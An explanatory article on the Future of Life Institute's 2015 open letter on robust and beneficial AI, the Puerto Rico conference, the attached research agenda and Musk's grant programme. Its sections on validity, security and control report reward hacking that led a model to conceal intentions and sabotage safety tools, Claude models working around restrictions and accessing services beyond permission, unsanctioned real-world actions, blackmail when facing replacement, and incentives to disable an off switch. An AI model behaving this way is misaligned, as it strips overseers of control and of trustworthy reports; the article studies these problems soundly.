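# The Future of Life Institute's January 2015 open letter on robust and beneficial AI

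## How did the letter come about, and what does it say?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, released the open letter "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" in January 2015. In four paragraphs totalling a little over 400 words, the signatories ask for research that would make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people want. FLI had circulated the text at a closed conference in Puerto Rico the week before. It attached a twelve-page list of research questions, the priorities document, to the letter. Many of the best-known AI researchers of the time signed, as did the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who soon gave FLI $10 million for such research.

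### AI in 2014 and the people worried about it

AI had improved quickly in the few years before the letter. In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the Puerto Rico conference, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman attributed this mainly to machines starting to see and hear, after more than fifty years of research. Older planning and reasoning programs had relied on people to describe their surroundings to them, and now another program could do it. Selman also credited deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power, and many researchers had moved on in the meantime. By the time of the letter, Google, Facebook and Baidu were spending on a scale new to the field. Google had bought the British laboratory DeepMind in January 2014.

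This progress led some people to worry about superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people at almost all cognitive tasks. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book called *Superintelligence* in 2014. Much of the worry depends on the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-sustaining rise in ability as AI systems improve themselves. In 1965, the mathematician Irving Good described how a machine that surpasses people at designing machines could design a better one, which could then do the same.

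Hawking brought the idea to newspaper readers in May 2014, in The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. His co-authors were Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, and they complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem. In August Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", a remark quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*. That October he told an audience at MIT that he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level, according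 to *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In early December Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" (*Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*).

FLI came out of the same circle. It launched at MIT on 24 May 2014 with a panel discussion on technologies from synthetic biology to AI (Tegmark, 2014, *FLI launch event @ MIT*). The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists five founders: Tegmark, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the statistics student Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychology researcher Meia Chita-Tegmark. Volunteers still ran the organisation when the letter came out. Hawking and Musk, the two most famous signatories, were already on its scientific advisory board (The Register, 2015, *Hawking and friends*).

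AI researchers had looked at the long-term question before, and most of those involved were not worried. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading scientific society, convened a panel on long-term AI futures under Selman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The panel, the only forerunner that the letter's signatories name, met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested outreach to explain to the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But its members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be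 valuable, which is close to what the letter asks for.

The two chairs wrote in 2009 that AI scientists found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. Five years later, Selman told the Puerto Rico audience that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds and now saw human-level AI approaching, but that they had "no consensus on what should be done" about it.

### The Puerto Rico conference

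FLI's first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran in San Juan from the evening of Friday 2 January 2015 to midday on Monday 5 January. About 80 people attended, according to FLI's review of its year, *2015* (Conn, 2015). The programme is published in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (Future of Life Institute, 2015). The eleven-member scientific committee included Russell, Selman, Horvitz, Tegmark, Google's research director Peter Norvig and the three founders of DeepMind. Funding and organisational support came from FLI, CSER and Tallinn, who had co-founded both organisations. The backers were therefore a small group already committed to the cause, although the committee included mainstream AI researchers.

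The organisers excluded the press and applied the Chatham House Rule, under which nobody could share a participant's talk or remarks without that person's permission. They said this was to encourage candour and constructive discussion. Many speakers later released their slides, but there is no public record of what people said in the debates.

Each of the four themes had a three-hour session:

- **Economics.** Speakers asked how to gain from automation while limiting harm to workers.
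- **Human-level AI.** Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University discussed how it might arrive, and when.
- **The intelligence explosion.** The session carried the subtitle "science or fiction?".
- **Law and ethics.** The programme posed the case of self-driving cars that halve the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States and bring their makers 16,000 lawsuits.

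Musk spoke on the Sunday afternoon, in the session on the intelligence explosion, where the programme listed him after Bostrom, Selman and Tallinn. The session covered what would probably follow such an explosion, whether people could contain the resulting system, and whether "friendly AI" was feasible. The panel included Shane Legg of DeepMind and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that had worked on these questions for years. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who had predicted the end of the human era in a 1993 essay on a coming "technological singularity", was also on the panel.

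The letter circulated during the meeting, and in FLI's own account, Conn writes that "essentially everyone" had signed by the end. That may be a slight overstatement. The reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton and the economists Robin Hanson and Andrew McAfee are on the conference programme but not on the list of earliest signatories that AAAI's magazine later printed, though they may have signed afterwards.

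### The argument of the letter

The letter's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) begins with a short history. For about twenty years, AI research had centred on intelligent agents, which are systems that perceive and act in an environment. "Intelligence" here meant roughly the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. Shared theory, more data and more processing power had brought successes in speech recognition, image classification, translation and driverless vehicles.

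In the second paragraph, the signatories describe a "virtuous cycle". Once a technique leaves the laboratory and earns revenue, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, so companies invest more in research, which produces further improvements. The signatories infer that AI's effect on society will probably grow. They call the possible benefits huge and an end to disease and poverty "not unfathomable".

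The signatories argue that if AI is going to become more capable anyway, researchers should work on its benefit to society as well as on its capability. They present this as an expansion of the field, which had concentrated on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose", meaning that a planning or learning algorithm works the same way whatever goal its user gives it. They want research to ensure that increasingly capable systems are robust and beneficial, and write that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The work would involve law, economics and philosophy as well as computer science. The signatories say it could start at once, and point to the priorities document for examples.

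The letter's argument is modest, and most of its premises were hard to dispute in 2015. The least precise part is its central demand, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", because the letter does not define "we". A system that does what its owner wants may harm everybody else, and the letter's wording does not distinguish a robust system from a beneficial one.

The letter's omissions look as deliberate as its wording. The signatories do not ask for a pause, a ban or regulation, although Musk had spoken in favour of oversight less than three months earlier. The words "extinction", "superintelligence" and "risk" do not appear in the letter, though the priorities document does discuss superintelligence. The tone also differs from that of the May 2014 newspaper article, even though the letter reuses the article's sentence about benefits almost word for word. The article follows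 that sentence by saying that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history, while the letter says that researchers should study how to gain the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

Selman's slides suggest one practical reason for asking only for research. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but he expected them to find it much harder to restrict the underlying techniques, because face recognition already existed and driverless cars needed the same autonomy as weapons. He saw more promise in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate program to monitor it. Asking for research also let people sign who disagreed about nearly everything else. Even someone who thought the intelligence explosion was fiction could endorse every sentence, so a signature shows support for the research but gives little indication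 of whether the signatory feared superintelligence. FLI did ask for a pause in March 2023, in a different open letter.

### Who signed, and when

FLI's list of prominent signatories includes both people who had debated the subject in San Juan and people who only added their names. The table separates them using the group photograph and participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015).

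| | Attended and signed | Signed only |
|---|---|---|
| Academic AI | Stuart Russell, Thomas Dietterich (AAAI president), Francesca Rossi, Bart Selman, Tom Mitchell | Geoffrey Hinton (also at Google), Yoshua Bengio, Leslie Kaelbling, Moshe Vardi |
| Company laboratories | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman (DeepMind), Ilya Sutskever (Google), Dileep George (Vicarious) | Yann LeCun (Facebook), Peter Norvig (Google), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Jensen Huang (Nvidia) |
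| Safety researchers | Nick Bostrom, Daniel Dewey, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano | Roman Yampolskiy, Steve Omohundro |
| Public figures | Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Harris | Stephen Hawking, Steve Wozniak, Martin Rees |

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, the three researchers most closely associated with deep learning, are all in the right-hand column. So are Norvig and Horvitz, who had served on the organising committee. Huang seems to have signed later than most of the others. His name comes last on FLI's list of prominent signatories, and it is missing from AI Magazine's reprint of the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which lists the earliest signatories in order of signing.

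FLI released the letter on Sunday 11 January 2015, although its page for the letter is now dated 28 October 2015. FLI's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), is dated 11 January, as is CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), which reproduces the full text. The October date probably reflects a move to a new website, which Conn places in that month. FLI's page about the January conference also has an October date.

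CSER counted over 70 signatories on 11 January, all of them AI scientists or safety researchers. The Register reported more than 150 the next day. Within days the total had passed 1,000, according to CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*. AI Magazine reported nearly 7,000 when its winter 2015 issue went to press. FLI's page now gives two numbers, "over 8,000" in the text and 11,251 on the counter above it, presumably because the text is out of date. The later totals are weaker evidence of opinion within the field than CSER's early count, because FLI had opened the letter to the public and, as AI Magazine's editor noted, the signatories included students, artists, filmmakers and health-care workers.

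### Soares's account

The fullest account of what the conference meant to people already working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, is *An Astounding Year*, which Nate Soares wrote for MIRI in July 2015. Soares had attended as a MIRI researcher and had since become its executive director. He estimated that fewer than five people had been working full-time on alignment a year earlier, and he placed the turning point at Puerto Rico. He had arrived expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk, but found quick agreement that many challenges lay ahead. He predicted that some people would one day call the conference the birthplace of the field.

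Soares had reasons to see it that way. MIRI had by then received $300,000 in grants from FLI, Russell and Selman had become its research advisers, and it was hiring. His post appeared the day before MIRI opened its summer fundraiser and ends with an appeal to the institute's supporters. His estimate of fewer than five also depends on a narrow definition. He put MIRI's own research team at three in July 2015, and Bostrom's institute in Oxford already employed people to study the risks of advanced AI, so he was probably counting only technical work of the kind MIRI did. Even so, his description of the mood fits that of Selman, an AI researcher whose own panel had played down the danger in 2009. Soares emphasized a "shared desire to work together to develop a response", while Selman, speaking before the conference had ended, saw no agreement yet on what the response should be.

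## What research did the attached document ask for?

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark drafted the priorities document, with major input from Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah. Dewey was then a research fellow at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, working on machine superintelligence. Many other people commented on the document, including Hassabis, Horvitz and Selman.

The document kept changing after the letter came out. One Future of Life Institute (FLI) copy is dated 23 January 2015, twelve days after the release. AI Magazine printed a revised version in its winter 2015 issue, and the authors posted nearly the same text online in February 2016. Most of the changes are small, but the conclusion has a new passage about people who had called the agenda "anti-AI", a label the authors "vigorously contest". FLI also compiled a much longer companion for prospective grant applicants, *A survey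 of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, with the same structure and extra chapters on forecasting and policy.

The short-term half of the priorities document covers systems that existed or seemed close in 2015, such as self-driving cars. The long-term half covers systems that might learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Both halves divide the technical research into verification, validity, security and control, and the short-term half also covers economics, law and ethics.

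*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* asks for forecasts of which jobs machines will take over, in what order, and what will happen to wages. It asks whether automation will widen inequality, whether policies such as apprenticeships or a basic income would help, and whether GDP would still be a useful measure. It also asks why some groups that do not need to work flourish, from ancient aristocrats to present-day Qataris, when unemployment usually makes people unhappy. On law, it takes up the conference programme's example of self-driving cars that save lives but expose their makers to lawsuits, and asks what legal framework would best secure the safety benefits. It also asks how such a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property, and how privacy rights should apply to software that interprets camera footage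 and emails. It takes no side on autonomous weapons, but asks whether they can comply with humanitarian law, whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to enforce a ban, who would be responsible for an attack, and whether the weapons might start wars by accident. The AI Magazine version also asks whether oppressors and terrorists would favour them. In *Artificial intelligence research call*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the inclusion of autonomous weapons.

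### Verification

Verification means proving that a system satisfies stated formal requirements. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" sums this up as the question "Did I build the system right?" Its example of success is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware). The kernel's developers had checked it mathematically against a specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. The document suggests that researchers could build AI systems on such foundations and then verify the AI designs too, by proving properties of separate modules and combining the proofs.

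AI is harder to verify than an operating system kernel, partly because its environment is harder to model. A proof about ordinary software relies on a fixed, known model of the machine, but a robot's designer knows only part of the robot's surroundings. It may be practical to prove only that the robot acts correctly given the information it has.

Learning adds a further difficulty. Statistical learning theory offers "probably approximately correct" guarantees: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule makes errors on no more than a fraction ε of new cases. The authors point out that these guarantees mostly cover unrealistically simple settings, and that even there they call for prohibitively large samples. The simplest textbook bound gives an idea of the scale. If a learner picks a rule that fits all its training data from |H| possible rules, the number of independent examples that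 suffices is

m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. For an error rate of 1%, the formula gives about 2.2 billion examples. The guarantee holds only if the new cases come from the same source as the training data.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" calls for long-term work on verifying systems that modify or replace themselves, and describes an obstacle from mathematical logic. Suppose an AI system will install a successor only after proving it safe, and the successor will act on whatever it can prove in the same formal system, T. To approve the successor without inspecting each of its future proofs, the original must first prove that whatever T proves is true. This would imply that T is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem,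 a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The original could still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. According to the document, it was not yet clear whether anyone could overcome this obstacle. The obstacle applies to proof, so engineers could still gather evidence about a successor by testing it.

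Work on today's models is at a much earlier stage, because their developers do not fully understand how they work. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term effort to explain neural networks completely and now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning may be getting less reliable, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors included János Kramár, a contributor to the open letter's priorities document. Interpretability is a different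 discipline from formal verification, but it would probably be hard to prove much about a large network's reasoning without a good account of its mechanisms.

### Validity

A system can pass verification and still do harm. The authors write a verification theorem in the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", and they identify two ways for such a theorem to be true and the outcome bad:

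- **The assumptions φ are false.** A car's designers might assume that pedestrians cross only at crossings. The theorem then guarantees nothing on a street where a child runs out between parked cars.
- **The behaviour satisfies ψ but people do not want it.** The designers wrote down the wrong requirement, or one that has bad effects when φ fails.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" illustrates a wrong requirement with an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner is required to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container. If the floor has 100 grams of dirt on it, a robot that cleans once and stops collects 100 grams. A robot that tips the dirt back out and starts again every ten minutes collects 600 grams in an hour. The second robot meets the requirement better, and a proof of that would be correct. The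 remedy is to require a clean floor instead of collected dirt. Even this requirement might need more work, since a robot could keep a floor clean by keeping people out of the room.

No proof can rule out mistakes of this kind. The Future of Life Institute article in AI Magazine explains that "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definitions to check ψ against. Validity, which the article defines as "Did I build the right system?", therefore involves ethics as well as engineering. Someone has to decide what good behaviour is in each application, and the standard has to require little enough computation to be used in an emergency.

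The long-term problem is that nobody can write out everything people care about. The document gives the example of turning a whole body of law into a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome. Even a literal translation was far beyond researchers' abilities, and it would work badly because legislators expect people to apply the law flexibly. A system might instead learn concepts from examples, but then researchers need to know whether those concepts will still be accurate in radically new situations.

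One proposal is for the system to learn values from behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward and the system looks for behaviour that maximises it. In the inverse version, the system observes behaviour and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour sensible. If a person repeatedly takes a longer route that avoids a busy road, the system may infer that the person values safety or quiet more than time.

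That example also shows a weakness, since safety and quiet explain the detour equally well. A reward that is the same for every outcome would explain it too, because then every route is equally good. People also act against their own wishes. The January version has the system treat the person as a reinforcement learner, while the AI Magazine version has it assume a "rational or nearly rational actor". Under either assumption, a system observing a smoker who has tried for years to quit might conclude that they want to smoke. The document mentions methods that make other assumptions about how people choose, but it does not say which would work.

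Reinforcement learning also gives a capable system a reason to manipulate its own reward. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" compares this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The designer means the reward signal to track success at a task, but training selects for whatever raises the signal. If the system can alter the sensor or program that produces the signal, it may get more reward that way than by doing the task. The vacuum cleaner, by contrast, does not tamper with its dirt counter but exploits what the counter measures.

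Researchers now call both kinds of behaviour reward hacking and have seen it lead to other misconduct. Anthropic described one case in a November 2025 paper, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. The company trained an experimental model on real coding tasks used in developing Claude. The model went on to conceal its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to. The priorities document covers agents that seize their rewards, but not the possibility that cheating on one task could lead to bad behaviour on others.

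### Security

Security means preventing unauthorised parties from manipulating a system. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" connects short-term security with verification, because attackers often exploit bugs that a proof would have ruled out, such as Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software. The paper says attackers will probably use AI, and suggests that defenders use it too, to detect intrusions, analyse malicious software and find flaws in code. In the long term, if the problems of validity and control remain unsolved, it says researchers may need "containers" for AI systems that could do harm in less restricted settings.

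"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" says it is unclear whether progress in AI will make security easier or harder overall, but that "from a cryptographic perspective" the contest seems to favour defenders. It does not explain why. The claim may be based on encryption keys, where adding one bit takes the owner almost no extra computation but doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try.

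A result from December 2026 makes that view look less comforting. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models named in the title broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the network had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

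The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore measured attacks against a weak defence. It also doesn't contradict the point about cryptography, since an intruder who finds a misconfigured account doesn't need to break the encryption. But a company has to close every such gap to keep attackers out, so an advantage in cryptography may do little to secure a whole network. Defenders could use the same models to look for gaps first, much as the authors proposed in 2015.

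### Control

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" sums up control as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Its short-term discussion of control is mainly about vehicles and weapons. A person might approve each action or supervise and step in when necessary, and engineers need to work out how a self-driving car should hand over to its driver.

In the long term, a capable system might resist correction. Following work by Omohundro and Bostrom, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* argues that avoiding shutdown is a natural subgoal of almost any task, even for a system with no fear or survival instinct, because a system that has been switched off cannot finish. Suppose a system scores 100 only if it completes its task, loses 1 point for disabling its off switch, and otherwise has a 10% chance of being switched off before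 it finishes. Its expected score is 90 if it leaves the switch alone and 99 if it disables it. By the same reasoning, the system would resist attempts to change its goal. The argument also suggests that it would acquire resources such as information and freedom of action, which help with many tasks.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" calls a system "corrigible", a term from Soares and colleagues, if it does not behave this way. An obvious approach is to give the system points for being shut down, but the number is hard to choose. With 50 points for shutdown in the example above, leaving the switch alone is worth 95, so the system still does better by disabling it. With 150 points, it does best by provoking people into switching it off. Setting the reward at exactly 100 removes both incentives, but the designer would have to keep the two values equal as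 circumstances change, and the system would have no reason to repair a broken switch. The paper says that work on corrigibility looks "tractable and useful". It also recommends research on the intelligence explosion, while quoting the AAAI panel's scepticism about the idea.

In recent incidents, AI systems have gotten around restrictions, which is related to resisting shutdown but less serious. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* listed cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In most of them, Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

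An earlier test by the AI Security Institute had more serious results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. These incidents fit the authors' reasoning fairly well, because a restriction, like a shutdown, can keep the system from finishing its task. Unclear instructions may also explain some of them.

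Anthropic has responded partly with controls outside the model. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier resembles the separate monitoring program that Selman suggested in Puerto Rico, and it does not depend on the model being corrigible.

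Self-preservation has also appeared in tests, but Anthropic explains it differently. Earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where they faced replacement. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic now believes this behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says newer models no longer do it. If Anthropic is right, better training can remove the behaviour, but that would not settle the older argument, which concerns any system that pursues a goal effectively, regardless of its training data.

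### The insurance argument

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argues that such problems were worth studying in 2015, even though no system came close to posing them. It says few researchers would confidently call the chance of human-level AI negligible, given how badly experts had predicted other technologies. Ernest Rutherford, for example, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The document picks examples that suit its argument, and AI has its own history of overly optimistic forecasts, but the argument requires only that confident dismissal be unwise. The document then compares research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably not burn down.

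The comparison leaves out several steps. Let p be the probability of a disaster, r the share of that probability that research removes, L the size of the loss and C the cost of the research. On expected value, the research is worth funding if

p × r × L > C

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" calls the probability of building human-level AI non-negligible, so p also depends on how likely such AI is to cause a disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that these chances are 20% and 5%, which makes p 1%. Let the loss be $10 trillion and the research cost $10 million, the size of Musk's donation. If research removes 0.1% of the risk, its expected benefit is $100 million, ten times the cost. If it removes 0.01%, it breaks even. At 0.001% the expected benefit is $1 million, a tenth of the cost, and at zero there is no benefit, however large the loss.

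An insurance contract fixes what the company will pay, but nobody knows in advance how much early research will help. The argument therefore also needs the premise that early research helps, which "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" does not establish. It says that various lines of work "could" or "may" be useful, and it gives little support for its judgement that corrigibility looks tractable. It also does not compare research in 2015 with the same research ten years later, when people would have real systems to experiment on. Starting early makes most sense if the problems take longer to solve than the warning time allows.

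The record since then only partly supports the premise. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* correctly anticipated that AI systems would exploit their rewards and work around restrictions, so some of the problems could be identified in advance. But much of its long-term agenda assumes formal proofs and agents with explicit utility functions, and the leading models of 2026 are large neural networks whose goals nobody wrote down.

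## What did Elon Musk's $10 million pay for?

Musk announced the donation on 15 January 2015, four days after FLI released the letter. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He added that he agreed with them and was committing $10 million to a research programme that FLI would run. Musk presented the money as a response to the letter, but he may have decided earlier, since he had spoken at the Puerto Rico conference and already advised FLI. CSER (2015) announced that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

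FLI gave out $6 million of the pledge in a 2015 competition and $2 million in a second one in 2018. It is unclear what happened to the remaining $2 million.

### The 2015 competition

FLI called for proposals soon after the pledge. Applicants had until 1 March to send an outline of 300 to 1,000 words, and those who got through the first review had until 17 May to write a full proposal. The research had to make AI more robust or beneficial, not just more capable, and FLI pointed applicants to the priorities document for topics. Most of the money was for projects of up to three years, at $100,000 to $500,000 each.

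Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million.

Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, added the remaining $1,186,000. This is why the title of the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* gives a larger sum than Musk's pledge.

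Open Philanthropy joined partly because FLI had to spend Musk's money evenly over three years, at $2 million a year, but was choosing all the projects at once. If one-year projects took $400,000 of the first year's budget, for example, there would be no projects to use that amount in each of the next two years, and $800,000 would go unspent. Open Philanthropy's grant had no such condition, so it could pay for the shorter projects. Its programme officer Howie Lempel also persuaded many applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

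FLI has published different totals for the round. Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1 million, but the 37 grants listed there add up to $6,704,830. FLI's current web page for the round, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The listed amounts were the panel's recommendations. FLI paid multi-year grants one year at a time, on condition that the work went well, so some teams may have received less.

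### The winning projects

The table shows seven of the 37 grants.

| Lead researcher | Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | $1,500,000 | A joint Oxford-Cambridge centre for research on AI policy |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | $342,727 | AI systems that learn what people want by observing them |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | $250,000 | Simple mathematical models of AI systems that accept correction |
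| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | $200,000 | Robots that explain their decisions |
| Bas Steunebrink, IDSIA (Switzerland) | $196,650 | Testing self-improving systems through experience |
| Heather Roff, Denver | $136,918 | Human control of autonomous weapons |
| Katja Grace, MIRI | $49,310 | Forecasts of AI progress |

The average grant was about $181,000, or $145,000 without the Oxford-Cambridge centre, which took 22% of the money. The median was $125,000.

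Russell's project addressed a problem with learning people's values from their behaviour, since people often fail to get what they want. For example, an AI system should not take the lack of a cure for cancer as evidence that people don't want one. Owain Evans of Oxford received $227,212 for a related project on people who procrastinate or act on impulse. Evans planned to include such errors in the model of the person, then compare the system's conclusions with what people said they preferred.

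The panel also funded researchers who disagreed about method. Fallenstein wanted formal foundations for the study of powerful AI systems. Ramana Kumar of Cambridge received $36,750 to write software that tested partial solutions to the Gödel obstacle, which makes it hard to prove that a successor system is safe. Steunebrink thought this approach was a mistake because the proofs depend on idealised assumptions about the world. He proposed instead that a self-improving system make small, reversible changes to itself and keep the ones that work well over time.

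Veloso's team worked with mobile service robots. They planned to generate explanations from logs of what the robots had sensed and done, so that a person could ask why a robot took an action and then correct it. Roff proposed to work out what governments should mean by "meaningful human control" of weapons, a phrase that diplomats had adopted without defining. She also planned a public dataset of existing weapons with autonomous functions. The campaign group Article 36 would take the results to diplomats.

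The centre joined Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute with CSER. Bostrom said in the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that the grant would help form the world's largest group of computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and policy analysts working on the subject.

Some of the smaller grants paid for very little staff time. Grace (2015) calculated in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the FLI grant and $8,700 from Bostrom's institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and the website. The programme also supported a workshop that Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford organised at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop helped the field grow, but Steinhardt was one of its technical advisers.

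### How the panel chose

One of FLI's 16 reviewers was Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded Anthropic. In the first round, Amodei argued for 11 proposals, and ten advanced. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that the ten would have failed without his support. Four eventually received grants, and the panel rejected another four. The other two were either rejected or withdrawn.

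Open Philanthropy saw the proposals and the panel's written reports, and was pleased with the decisions. It judged that the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor people already working on AI safety. However, the two largest project grants went to members of FLI's scientific advisory board: Russell, who had also helped to draft the priorities document, and Francesca Rossi of Padua, who received $275,000. Both were well-known researchers with relevant proposals, so this is not evidence of favouritism, but it makes the panel's independence more important, and Open Philanthropy did not discuss that independence in its account.

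Open Philanthropy did report several problems with how FLI ran the competition:

- Some applicants could not tell what kinds of research were eligible.
- FLI limited overheads, the share of a grant that a university keeps for its general costs, to 15%. Some applicants did not know whether or when to negotiate this with their universities.
- FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to win, although its call had offered $100,000 to $500,000 for most projects.
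- FLI's estimate of how many first-round proposals were very strong was too high. Open Philanthropy thought FLI had mixed motives, because it was asking for money while also advising on how to spend it.

The advice about budgets seems to have had an effect. Twelve of the 37 grants were for less than $100,000, and four project grants were between $98,000 and $100,000, which suggests that applicants cut their budgets to fit.

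It may also have driven away some good applicants. Several told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing, though they stayed in. Other applicants, from leading institutions, did withdraw strong proposals between the rounds. Open Philanthropy never learned why, but suspected that small budgets and long applications had made the competition less worthwhile, and that this partly explained why so few winning projects involved deep learning. One exception was Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech, who received $121,642 to work out when a deep network's answer is likely to be wrong. The shortage of deep learning projects was a serious gap, because deep learning was already behind much of the progress that had prompted the letter.

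### The 2017 assessment

The most detailed public evaluation of the grants is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, written when the projects had been running for about a year and a half. By FLI's count, the projects had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, slightly more than one per grant, which seems reasonable for the money. FLI also counted 87 workshops that grant recipients had organised or taken part in, but this figure is less informative because attending a workshop was enough for it to count.

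Open Philanthropy sorted most of the projects by how useful it thought they were:

- Four seemed particularly likely to help the field grow.
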